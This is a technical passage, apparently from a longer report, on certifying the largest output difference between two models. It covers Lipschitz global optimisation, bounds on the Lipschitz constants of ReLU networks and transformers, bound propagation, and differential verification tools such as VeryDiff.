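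A cleverer search order doesn't help. After any search on the function that is zero everywhere, the spike can be placed in a gap between the inputs the search tried. On the new function, the search gets the same answers, so it tries the same inputs and stops at the same point. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) uses spikes of this kind to show that without some limit on the function's smoothness, no algorithm can accept a target accuracy and stop by itself once it has reached it.

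Choosing inputs at random doesn't help much either. Divide the region into 100,000 cells and let a random search make 1,000 queries on the zero function. The cells' chances of receiving a query add up to at most 1,000, so some cell has a chance of at most 1 percent. If the spike is in that cell, the search misses it at least 99 percent of the time. Baritompa and Stephens (1996) prove in *Global optimization requires global information* that a deterministic search without global information, even one that runs forever, has to try inputs arbitrarily close to every point of the region to find the true maximum. They also prove that adding randomness does not remove this limitation.

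The largest deviation the lender finds by querying the model is a lower bound on the maximum. If 1,000 inputs chosen at random from the region all have deviations below 0.2, the lender can also be 95 percent confident that deviations of 0.2 or more fill less than 0.3 percent of the region. This limits how common large deviations are, but not how large they can be. With queries alone, the only upper bound on the deviation comes from the known range of the outputs.

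A Lipschitz constant limits how narrow a spike of a given height can be. If g changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, a spike of height 0.9 must extend at least 0.225 on each side of its tip, so some of the 1,000 queries will land on it. The tallest spike that fits between two queries has a height of about 0.002.

A constant estimated from the queries themselves can be too small. One such estimate multiplies the steepest slope between any two queries by a safety factor. *On Using Estimates of Lipschitz Constants in Global Optimization* (1990) gives a class of one-feature functions whose maximum this procedure misses however large the factor is. If every answer is zero, as above, the steepest observed slope is zero, and so is any multiple of it. AdaLIPO, a more careful method that Bouttier and colleagues discuss, keeps spending some of its queries on random inputs to improve its estimate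 of L. They point out that its guarantee becomes meaningless if two random queries are too unlikely to reveal a slope close to the function's steepest. The lender therefore needs a constant that someone has proved, either from the vendor's formula or from how the vendor built the model.

### The cost of a grid

If the model has a proven Lipschitz constant L, the simplest method is to query it on a grid. Each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest difference in any feature (ℓ∞). The grid divides the region into cubes with sides of 2ε/L, and the model is queried at the centre of each. Every input is then within ε/L of a queried one, so the true maximum is at most ε above the highest value found.

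The number of cubes is about (L/2ε) for each feature, multiplied together d times. Researchers usually leave out the factor of 2 and write the cost as (L/ε)^d. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, each feature needs ten values:

| Features | Queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 116 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 billion years |

A loose constant requires more queries for the same reason. If the true constant is 1 but the vendor can prove only that it is at most 2, the grid needs twice as many values of each feature. With ten features, that multiplies the number of queries by 1,024.

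### The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm

Piyavskii and Shubert published a method in 1972 that chooses each query based on earlier results, whereas a grid fixes all its queries in advance. The method uses the upper envelope, which is the tightest upper bound that the known values and L allow. At each step, it queries the input where this bound is highest, then recomputes the bound. The function cannot exceed the envelope's highest value anywhere in the region, so that value is a certified ceiling.

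Suppose a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 has L = 4, and the first two queries give f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The first value limits f(x) to at most 4x, and the second limits it to at most 1 + 4(1 − x). These lines meet at x = 0.625, where both equal 2.5, so the certified upper bound is 2.5 and the next query is at 0.625.

If the value there is 0.8, the single peak of the envelope becomes two lower ones, at x = 0.4125 and x = 0.8375. Both have a height of 1.65, the average of the old ceiling and the new value. This always happens with one feature, since the old limit falls away from its peak at slope L while the new limit rises from the queried value at the same slope, and they meet halfway. Let the next two values be 0.9 and 1.1:

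| Query | Value found | Certified ceiling | Highest value so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.8 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.4125 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.8375 | 1.1 | 1.375 | 1.1 | 0.275 |

The third row shows no progress because the other peak of 1.65 remained. After five queries, the maximum lies between 1.1 and 1.375. Five evenly spaced queries, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, would have guaranteed in advance an accuracy of only 0.4.

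The algorithm saves queries by avoiding regions where the function is low. In the example, no input below 0.275 can give a value above 1.1, because the limit there is 4x. More generally, if a queried value is Δ below the true maximum, every later query is at least Δ/L away from that input. This is because the envelope equals the known value at that input, is at least as high as the true maximum wherever the algorithm queries next, and cannot rise by Δ over a distance shorter than Δ/L.

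With many features, finding the highest point of the envelope becomes a hard problem. Bouttier and colleagues relate it to dividing space into the zones nearest to each queried point, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of features. A simpler method, DOO, divides the region into cells and gives each cell an upper limit equal to the model's output at the cell's centre plus L times the cell's size. It then splits the cell with the highest limit. Apart from the queries themselves, DOO needs modest computing time, of order n log n for n queries. However, if each split halves a cell along every feature, one split with ten features creates 1,024 new cells, and each needs a query. Bouttier and colleagues conjecture that such simplified methods also need more queries than the original envelope method, by a constant factor.

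They also show that the method works under a weaker condition than a Lipschitz constant for the whole region. The function only has to fall away from one of its highest points at a rate of at most L, and it may jump elsewhere.

Some decision trees meet this condition. If the leaf with the highest value contains a ball of radius r, we can take the centre of the ball as the highest point. The output doesn't fall within distance r of that point, and beyond it falls by at most J, the difference between the tree's highest and lowest outputs, so J/r is a valid constant. If J is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the constant is 8. However, a lender who can only query the tree doesn't know r, and can miss a tiny leaf with an extreme value, as with the hidden spike.

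### Finding the maximum and certifying it

A search can find the worst input long before anyone can prove that it is the worst. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies how many queries the proof takes. After every query, the algorithm must report the best input so far and a limit on how far its value may be below the true maximum. The limit must be correct for every function with Lipschitz constant L.

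An example from nuclear engineering shows why the second report matters. The function returns the k-effective multiplication factor of an arrangement of nuclear material. A higher value means a higher hazard, and at 1 the chain reaction sustains itself. Suppose a search over possible arrangements finds a highest value of 0.93. That result alone doesn't rule out an untested arrangement reaching 1, but a certificate of 0.02 guarantees that none exceeds 0.95. Bachoc and colleagues note that safety authorities may require such a guarantee.

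They prove that the number of queries needed to find and certify the maximum to within ε is roughly proportional to

∫ over C of dx / ( f* − f(x) + ε )^d,

where f* is the true maximum. Each part of the region adds to the cost according to how close the function comes to its maximum there. Where the function is far below f*, one query rules out a large neighbourhood. Where it is within ε of f*, queries have to be about ε/L apart.

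The formula leaves out factors that depend on L and on the number of features, and the upper and lower limits on the cost also differ by a logarithm of 1/ε. It is therefore better for comparing functions than for predicting a number of queries. Here are three functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.01:

| Function | Shape at the maximum | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | sharp peak | 4.6 |
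| 1 − x² | rounded peak | 14.7 |
| 1 | flat everywhere | 100 |

A flat function is the easiest to maximise, because any query finds the maximum, but it takes the most queries to certify. Certifying the maximum to within ε requires a full grid of about (L/ε)^d queries, because a bump slightly taller than ε could fit in any gap between queries wider than about 2ε/L.

The best result for the lender is that the vendor's new version is identical to the old one. The difference function g is then zero everywhere, and the first query finds the maximum deviation of zero. But proving by queries alone that the two versions agree to within ε still takes as many queries as for any pair of models with the same L.

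Bachoc and colleagues show that their lower limit on the number of queries applies even to an algorithm designed for one particular function, because its certificate still has to hold for every other function that would have given the same answers. Their proof compares the original function with two altered versions, one with a small bump added in a gap between queries and one with the bump subtracted. The algorithm gets the same answers from all three functions, so it recommends the same input for each. If it makes too few queries, the value at that input is more than ε below the maximum for at least one of them.

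The lower limit assumes that L is larger than the function's true constant. If the two are equal, the search can need far fewer queries. For example, the function L·‖x‖ on a ball of radius 1 rises from zero at the centre to L at the edge. A first query at the centre shows that the maximum is at most L, and a second anywhere on the edge returns L, so the search ends after two queries. Bachoc and colleagues regard this case as a curiosity, because it is hard to see how someone could know the exact constant of a function they can only query.

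A lender can often save more queries by checking only whether the deviation stays within its tolerance. If its policy tolerates deviations of up to 0.3, it can stop as soon as the certified ceiling falls below 0.3. When the two models are identical and L is 1, each query covers every input within a distance of 0.3, so two values per feature are enough. With ten features, that takes 1,024 queries, compared with 10¹⁰ to find the maximum to within 0.05. The saving is smaller if the true maximum deviation is close to the tolerance, because the search then needs more queries near the inputs where that maximum occurs.

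Experiments on these search methods usually measure only how large a value each method finds. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) proposes a method for functions with an unknown Lipschitz constant and compares it with ten others, including AdaLIPO. Each method gets the same number of queries and is scored by the highest value it finds, averaged over 100 repetitions. This is a sensible way to choose a method for finding large deviations, but a high score doesn't show how much larger the missed deviations could be.

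### Near-optimality dimension

Much of the theory behind this kind of search comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Researchers measure success by simple regret, the gap between the true maximum and the best value found after a given number of queries. They describe a function's difficulty with a number called the near-optimality dimension, v.

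To find v, collect all the inputs whose values are within ε of the maximum and count how many separate balls of radius ε fit among them. As ε shrinks, this count grows roughly like (1/ε)^v. With a small v, the good inputs are concentrated in a few places and the search can home in on them. Bouttier and colleagues work out three cases for d features:

- Near a sharp, cone-shaped peak, the inputs within ε of the maximum form a ball whose radius is proportional to ε. The number of smaller balls that fit inside stays the same as ε shrinks, so v = 0.
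- Near a rounded, quadratic peak, the ball's radius is proportional to √ε. About (√ε/ε)^d small balls fit inside, which is (1/ε)^(d/2), so v = d/2.
- If the function is constant, the whole region qualifies, so v = d.

When the answers are exact, the simple regret of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm after n queries shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/v), or exponentially if v is 0. When each answer contains random noise, the rate is about n^(−1/(v+2)). The extra 2 arises because an analyst has to average about 1/ε² repeated queries to measure one value to within ε, and has to do this at each of the (1/ε)^v places worth examining.

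For four features and a million queries, leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates give these factors:

| Shape | v | Exact answers | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak | 0 | exponentially small | 0.001 |
| Rounded peak | 2 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Flat everywhere | 4 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The last row is too pessimistic about finding the maximum, since any single exact query finds the maximum of a constant function. Bouttier and colleagues give a finer bound that gets this case right by counting only the inputs whose values fall short of the maximum by more than ε. They also point out that one value of v may not describe a function at every scale. For example, a peak can be cone-shaped from a distance and rounded at the tip, so a rough search is fast and only the last refinements are slow.

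The omitted constants can be enormous. In Bouttier and colleagues' bound for the sharp peak, one of them is 9^d, or about 3.5 billion for ten features.

### Wei and colleagues' argument

Wei and colleagues use this theory to argue that interpretability makes the maximum deviation easier to estimate. They consider models that may be randomised, so g is the difference between two average outputs, and each query returns a noisy value of g. They search with HOO, which is designed for noisy answers and described in *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010). Like DOO, HOO keeps splitting the most promising part of the region.

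If both models are black boxes, Wei and colleagues bound the simple regret after q queries by a constant times

(ln q / q)^(1/(v+2)).

If both are interpretable in their sense, the analyst can list the pieces on which each model is Lipschitz of some order β. Let π be the number of non-empty overlaps between the two models' pieces. The analyst gives each overlap an equal share of the queries, q/π, and runs HOO inside it. Wei and colleagues state that v is at most d/β within each overlap, and putting this worst value into the exponent gives β/(d + 2β). The regret over the whole region is at most the largest regret in any overlap, so it is bounded by a constant times

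(π / q)^(β/(d+2β)).

If only one model is interpretable, they find no improvement on the first bound, because the black box may be very rough. They conclude that interpretability reduces the regret, because π is small for interpretable models, while v may be much larger than d/β for black boxes.

Even if the conclusion is right, it is about search error, not the size of the deviation. With the insurer's duplicated $100 fee, one exact query reduces the regret to zero, but the deviation is still $100. The bounds also contain unspecified constants, so the lender can't get a certificate by adding a bound to the best value found.

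The size of the gain depends on v. If v equals d/β, the two exponents are identical. With four features, β = 1 and a million queries, ln q is 13.8, so the black-box factor is (13.8/1,000,000)^(1/6), or 0.155. For interpretable models with eight overlaps, the factor is (8/1,000,000)^(1/6), or 0.141. It is lower only because 8 is smaller than 13.8, so with 14 overlaps the interpretable models would have the worse bound.

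A black box can be at a real disadvantage only if v exceeds d/β, which cannot happen with ordinary distance. A region with d features has room for only about (1/ε)^d separate balls of radius ε, whatever the function does, so v never exceeds d. Since β is at most 1 for any piece on which the output varies, d/β is never below d.

The black-box bound requires g to be Lipschitz around its maximum, but the analyst can choose how to measure distance. A function of order ½, such as one with a square-root cusp, meets this requirement only if the analyst replaces each distance by its square root. A ball of radius ε in the new distance has radius ε² in the original one, so many more balls fit into the region and v can reach 2d. With four features, v = 8 raises the black-box factor to 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the interpretable models.

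So the gain exists if the black box has a lower order of smoothness than the interpretable pieces. But a black box is not necessarily less smooth. For example, a ReLU network behind an online service is Lipschitz, so v is at most d and the gain disappears. Wei and colleagues' remark about Lipschitz networks suggests that the better bound comes from smoothness rather than interpretability.

The black-box bound may even be the tighter one, because it uses the function's own v, while the interpretable bound uses the worst possible v in every piece. Bubeck and colleagues show that if a function has finitely many highest points and the searcher knows how smooth the function is around them, the rate doesn't depend on the number of features. Such a black box has v = 0, and its factor after a million queries is 0.004. Making the same assumption inside the interpretable pieces would improve their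 bound too, and most of the difference would disappear again.

### Noise, exact answers and known structure

Both of Wei and colleagues' rates include the penalty for noise, which doesn't apply to most deployed predictive models because they are deterministic. Without noise, the corresponding factor in the four-feature example is (8/1,000,000)^(1/4), or 0.053 instead of 0.141.

A plain grid compares well with either number. A million queries allow 31 values for each of four features, so if g has a constant of 1 in ℓ∞ distance over the whole region, the grid certifies the maximum to within 0.016. The noisy rate is slower. Halving its factor takes 64 times as many queries, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 8 × 10¹² queries. With ten features, the factor after a million queries is still 0.38, which is too large to be very informative because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed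 1.

An analyst who knows the models' structure can usually use the exact methods instead of searching. For two trees with eight overlapping pairs of leaves, the exact methods take eight evaluations. Wei and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper that the analyst has full access to both models. Under that assumption, it would make little sense to run a million queries on a model whose structure can be read directly.

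Some combinations fall between the two approaches. Wei and colleagues' exact method for two logistic regressions measures the deviation in log-odds, so a lender who wants the largest difference in probability may have to search for it. Because the lender has both models' formulas, it can compute a valid Lipschitz constant and use the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm or DOO to get a certified bound on that difference.

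One readable model can also help more than the third case suggests. Suppose the reference is an eight-leaf tree and the assessed model is a network with a proven constant L. Their difference jumps only at the borders of the tree's leaves, which the lender knows, so it can search each leaf separately, using L as the constant, and take the highest of the eight ceilings. If the tree were a black box too, an unseen jump could make the ceiling wrong. Wei and colleagues state that there is no gain when nothing is known about the black box, but they leave open whether further assumptions could improve this result.

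The bound is also more favourable to trees than the four-feature example makes it look. A constant piece satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every order β. As β grows, the exponent β/(d + 2β) approaches ½ and the bound becomes √(π/q), which no longer depends on the number of features. For eight overlaps (π = 8) and a million noisy queries (q = 10⁶), the bound is 0.003, all of it noise that remains after averaging. The bound is also pessimistic for models with several large pieces, because it treats each piece as if it were as wide as the whole region.

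The hidden spike is the strongest argument for Wei and colleagues' position. HOO, DOO and the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm all require the function's smoothness to be specified in advance. A black box doesn't come with that information, so even the slower of the two bounds may be unavailable. A readable model supplies the pieces and the constants, so the analyst can query every piece, however small.

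## Neural networks: how well can the constant be known?

The vendor of a neural network has the weights, which its customers lack, so it could try to prove a Lipschitz constant and publish it. Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant because it is continuous and piecewise linear, but the constant is hard to compute. The upper bounds that are fastest to compute can be too high by dozens of orders of magnitude, and tighter ones take much longer.

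Each layer of a basic network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants called biases. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU to each entry of the result.

### The product of the layers' norms

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch the ℓ2 length of a vector. Adding a bias doesn't change the distance between two inputs, and ReLU never increases it. By the rule for functions applied in sequence, the constant of a network with k hidden layers is therefore at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices:

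L ≤ ‖W₀‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

An analyst can compute the product of the layers' spectral norms even for a very large network, but it may be far above the true constant. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units that both compute max(0, x), and output the first unit minus the second. The output is zero for every x, so the true constant is 0. The first layer's weights are (1, 1) and the last layer's are (1, −1), so each layer has a spectral norm of √2 and the product is 2.

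The last layer stretches a vector by √2 only if the vector points along (1, −1), but the hidden units always produce vectors along (1, 1). The product does not account for such mismatches, and the errors multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers contributes a factor that is twice too large, the product is too large by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compare several tighter bounds. They start from the gradient, which for a ReLU network is

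∇f(x) = W_k · D_k(x) · … · D₁(x) · W₀.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Trying all combinations of ones and zeros gives a tighter bound than the product, but takes 2^N calculations for N hidden units. In the example, two of the four combinations have one unit on and the other off, which gives a slope of 1 or −1, so the bound is 1. This bound is still too high because no input turns on one unit without the other.

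Combettes and Pesquet found a cheaper improvement. They write each D as half the identity matrix plus half a matrix whose norm is at most 1, then multiply everything out. For one hidden layer, this gives

L ≤ ½ ( ‖W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖ ).

In the example W₁W₀ is zero, so the bound is ½(0 + 2) = 1. For k hidden layers the sum has 2^k terms, and the original product is only one of them.

Virmaux and Scaman split each weight matrix between the layers on either side of it, so they can search the on-off combinations one layer at a time. For three layers of 20 units each, that means about 3 million combinations instead of 10¹⁸. A layer with hundreds of units still has too many combinations to search, so they approximate the maximum.

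They also proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even approximating it is hard. These results concern the worst networks anyone could construct, so a method may still do well on a particular network. The main methods make different compromises:

| Method | What it returns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling gradients | lower bound | says nothing certain about untested inputs |
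| Product of norms | upper bound | extremely loose for deep networks |
| LipSDP | upper bound in ℓ2 distance | slow for deep and wide networks |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | upper bound in ℓ2 distance, over a ball | tightest on small balls |
| Mixed-integer programming | exact constant in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance | very small networks only |

### Sampling and the measured gap

The largest gradient length at any set of inputs is a lower bound on L. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared this lower bound with the product of norms. (For a network with several outputs, they use the spectral norm of the matrix of all its slopes.) In their smallest experiment, a network sorts points in a two-dimensional square with sides of length 10 into three classes:

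| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest slope at the training points | 135.8 |
| Largest slope at a million points across the square | 144.2 |
| Product of spectral norms | 389.1 |

The product is about 2.7 times the value from dense sampling, while sampling only the training points gives a value within 6 percent of the dense-sampling value. Khromov and Singh explain that the training points come this close because some of them lie near the boundaries between classes, where the network is steepest.

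The gap is far larger for ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers. The product was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the upper and lower bounds ended up about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Computing the lower bound on all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would have taken almost as much compute as training the network, so the researchers used a sample of 200,000.

Khromov and Singh checked whether the lower bound was missing much steeper inputs. They took the thousand images with the largest slopes in a smaller network, ResNet18, and made a million mixtures of them. The slopes at the mixtures were larger, but by less than a factor of two. They conclude that the constant that matters near the data is much closer to the lower bound than to the product.

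This is good evidence about typical images, but it can't replace an upper bound. Mixtures of images cover a tiny part of the space of pixel values, and an input region may extend well beyond the training data. Sampling can also miss a narrow, steep piece of the function that lies between the sampled inputs.

### LipSDP and its faster descendants

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, tracks the differences between two runs of the same network. If the input to a ReLU differs by u between the runs, its output differs by some a between 0 and u, so a(u − a) is never negative.

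In the example, the inputs to both hidden units differ by the same u. Let their outputs differ by a and b, so that the network's output differs by a − b. Then

u² − (a − b)² = 2a(u − a) + 2b(u − b) + (u − a − b)².

No term on the right can be negative, so |a − b| is at most |u| and L is at most 1. LipSDP automates the search for such identities. It chooses a multiplier for each unit (here both are 2) and finds the smallest constant for which the remaining terms form a sum of squares. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

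LipSDP can't give a bound below 1 here because its condition contains the weights but not the biases. The network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has the same weights, and its output rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Any method that uses only the weights must therefore return at least 1 for both networks.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative polynomial-time method. But its matrix grows with the total number of units, which causes severe problems for the deep and wide networks used in practice. According to the paper, even the improved versions scale much worse than the product of norms.

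Researchers have tried two main ways around this. EP-LipSDP rewrites the problem in terms of eigenvalues, and keeps LipSDP's optimal bound without requiring a general semidefinite solver (reviewed in Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*). The ECLipsE methods break the large matrix condition into a chain of small ones and solve them one layer at a time, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth.

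The latest methods in the second family also use the input region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) first works out which values each unit's input can take when the network's input stays in a given ball. A ReLU that is on throughout the ball has a slope of exactly 1 there, and one that is off throughout has a slope of 0. In the example, both units are on for every x between 1 and 2, so a and b both equal u and the bound falls to 0.

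Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. As the ball shrinks, their bound approaches the length of the gradient at the ball's centre, which is the best possible bound. A lender who cares about every possible applicant needs a bound over a much larger region, where many units can switch on or off, so the advantage over a global bound will probably be smaller.

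*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) uses a weaker definition of the constant that suits the maximum deviation. This local constant limits how far the output can move, per unit of distance, from its value at one chosen input, instead of comparing every pair of inputs in the region. For a single ReLU between −1 and 1, the ordinary constant is 1, but the constant measured from −1 is ½, because the output rises by at most 1 over a distance of 2. The method works on AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers, and gives bounds orders of magnitude tighter than the global product.

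**Exact computation.** Mixed-integer programming uses a yes-or-no variable to record whether each ReLU is on, and a solver searches the combinations for the largest gradient length. The solver can discard many combinations at once by proving that none beats the best found so far. According to Avant and Morgansen, the original version handles only very small networks and only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several newer exact methods, all of which still take exponential time.

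Even an exact constant may give only a loose bound over a wide region. The corner of Khromov and Singh's square is about 7.1 from its centre. With a constant of 144.2, the outputs could change by up to about 1,020 between the centre and the corner. They would change that much only if the network were equally steep along the whole line, but it is steepest near the class boundaries.

### Self-attention has no global constant

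Language models and many image models are transformers, which contain a component called self-attention. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. Self-attention compares each token's vector with all the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and returns a weighted average for that token. Moving one vector changes both the values being averaged and the weights.

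Take three tokens represented by single numbers, q, a and −a, and set all of the layer's parameters to 1. When q is 0, the three weights are equal and the output for q is 0. Raising q slightly shifts weight from −a to a. The size of the shift is proportional to a, and so is its effect on the average, which makes the slope grow with a². At q = 0 it is exactly (1 + 2a²)/3:

| a | Slope at q = 0 |
|---|---|
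| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

No single constant holds for every a. Kim and colleagues proved the general result in 2021, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) recount in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. For this reason, Khromov and Singh could give only lower bounds for a vision transformer.

A constant does exist if the vectors are bounded. Meyer and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues for one attention head (a single set of comparisons) with n tokens whose vectors have length at most r:

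L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n ).

V is the matrix that produces the values to be averaged, and A combines the matrices used in the comparisons. The bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, and Castin and colleagues show that this rate is correct for sequences of moderate length.

The resulting bounds can be large. Meyer and colleagues report that the longest token vectors in BERT-base, a widely used language model, have a length of around 30. With r = 30, 512 tokens and both matrix norms set to 1 for illustration, the bound is about 70,600 for one head in one layer, and a transformer applies many layers in sequence.

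Another bound, by Geshkovski and colleagues, doesn't grow with the number of tokens:

L ≤ ‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖r²) · exp(2‖A‖r²).

With r = 1 and norms of 1, this bound is about 30, which is tighter than the other bound for sequences of more than 58 tokens. With r = 30, it contains a factor of e^1800 and is too large to be useful.

The output range gives a better bound here than the constant does. Replacing one of the 512 tokens can move its vector by up to 60, so the constant of 70,600 would allow the layer's output to move by more than 4 million. But each output vector is an average of vectors no longer than 30, so it can move by at most 60, and all 512 together can move by at most 60 × √512, or about 1,360.

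### Distance between texts

A Lipschitz constant for a language model also requires a way to measure the distance between texts. The bound by Castin and colleagues uses the straight-line distance between two lists of token vectors, so the texts must have the same number of tokens. The bound by Geshkovski and colleagues uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures the least that the vectors in one collection must move to match those in another. This distance can compare texts of different lengths, and it ignores word order unless the vectors record each token's position.

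An analyst could instead count the changed tokens. This is easier to explain to a lender, but "I have missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment" differ by one word, while a paraphrase may change every word without changing the meaning. None of these distances reliably measures a difference in meaning, so a small constant doesn't guarantee that letters with similar meanings get similar scores.

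A ball around a token's vector also consists almost entirely of vectors that belong to no token. As with impossible applicants, including them can make the bound too high but never invalid. For a guarantee about actual letters, the analyst needs to work out which replacement words fall inside the ball.

### Bounding the output directly

The maximum deviation is a difference between outputs, so an analyst can bound the output range over the region directly instead of using the Lipschitz constant. The usual technique is bound propagation, which starts with the limits on the inputs and computes limits on every unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the output.

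The simplest version bounds each unit with an interval. In the network relu(x) − relu(x), if x lies between −1 and 1, each unit lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting these intervals gives an output range of −1 to 1, even though the output is always 0, because the intervals don't record that the two units are equal.

Linear bounds keep some of that information. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The difference between the two units is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is ½ for every x. By the same argument, it is at least −½.

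If the bound is still too wide, the analyst can split the region. For x below 0 both units return 0, and for x above 0 both return x. In each half the linear bounds are exact and the output range is zero. Splitting repeatedly, and dropping the parts that can't contain the worst case, is called branch and bound. On the interval from −1 to 1, with a known output of 0 at x = 0, the methods compare as follows:

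| Method | Limit on the size of the output |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2 |
| LipSDP | 1 |
| Intervals | 1 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0 |

Bound propagation often gives a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant does because it uses the biases and the position of the region, and doesn't apply the steepest slope to the whole distance. It can also be looser, especially when it uses plain intervals in a deep network, because intervals ignore the dependencies between units and the resulting error accumulates across layers. Bound propagation can also be applied to the gradient to get a local Lipschitz constant.

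Developers of neural network verification tools compare them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each test gives a network, an input region and a required property, and the tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The winner combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and tightens the bounds by adjusting their slopes with gradient ascent. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

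A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discourages guessing. SobolBox, which placed seventh, mostly samples inputs and improves on the most extreme ones. Its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound".

The test networks range from about 100 parameters to VGG-16's 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. In some of the VGG-16 tests, only one pixel can change. The two vision transformers have just two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify about 60 percent of images correctly. In their tests, each pixel can change by up to 1/255 of its range. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these tests, made the transformers shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

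Tests with few inputs can use larger regions. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, a standard test, have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. A mortgage network with a dozen features might be of similar size, so verifying it over a large box may be realistic. Success would depend on how many times the tool had to split the box.

These tools answer yes-or-no questions, but an analyst can use them to find a maximum by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, as with the curves of a neural additive model. An ordinary verifier can also bound the network's maximum deviation from a simple reference model. If the reference is a decision tree, the analyst works leaf by leaf, as with additive models. If it is linear, the analyst can build it into the network as an extra connection from the inputs to the output.

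### Comparing two networks

Finding two networks' output ranges separately usually gives a poor limit, as in *ReluDiff*'s example. Differential verification tracks the difference between the networks through each layer. Let h and h′ be the two networks' values at some layer, and W and W′ their next weight matrices. Leaving out the biases, the difference after multiplication is

Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′.

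The first term carries forward the existing difference, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. If the two versions have similar weights, both terms stay small. After a ReLU, the difference always lies between zero and its value before the ReLU, so it can shrink but not grow.

For example, let f(x) = relu(x) and f₀(x) = relu(1.01x), with x between −1 and 1. Computing each function's range separately shows only that f(x) − f₀(x) lies between −1.01 and 1. But the two values differ by at most 0.01 before the ReLU, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01, which is the true maximum deviation.

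*ReluDiff* and its successor, NeuroDiff, bound the difference at each layer above and below by linear functions of the input. VeryDiff, the tool that *Revisiting Differential Verification* introduces, uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of terms that vary between −1 and 1. These terms represent either inputs or approximation errors. When two values contain the same term, subtracting one value from the other cancels the part they share.

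When proving that two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other, VeryDiff had a median speedup over other tools of more than 10× in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5× in the ninth. Its median speedup over α,β-CROWN exceeded 300× on networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, after developers had removed some of the networks' weights.

The method helps much less with proving that two networks always choose the same class. Near a boundary between classes, a tiny difference in scores can change the decision, so a tight limit on the difference doesn't prove that the networks agree. *Revisiting Differential Verification* therefore proposes a weaker requirement that takes the network's confidence into account. For this requirement, VeryDiff certified 327 percent more cases than α,β-CROWN.

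These speedups depend on the two networks having similar structures and weights. A developer can expect that after pruning or slightly retraining a model, but not after training a replacement from new random weights. In the latter case, the second term in the formula is large from the first layer onwards. In general, deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the standard verification problem.

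*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends the approach by adapting VeryDiff to compare a network with a version whose polynomial activation functions make it suitable for encrypted data. The original network is in effect the reference model, and the paper bounds the largest difference between the two networks in any output.

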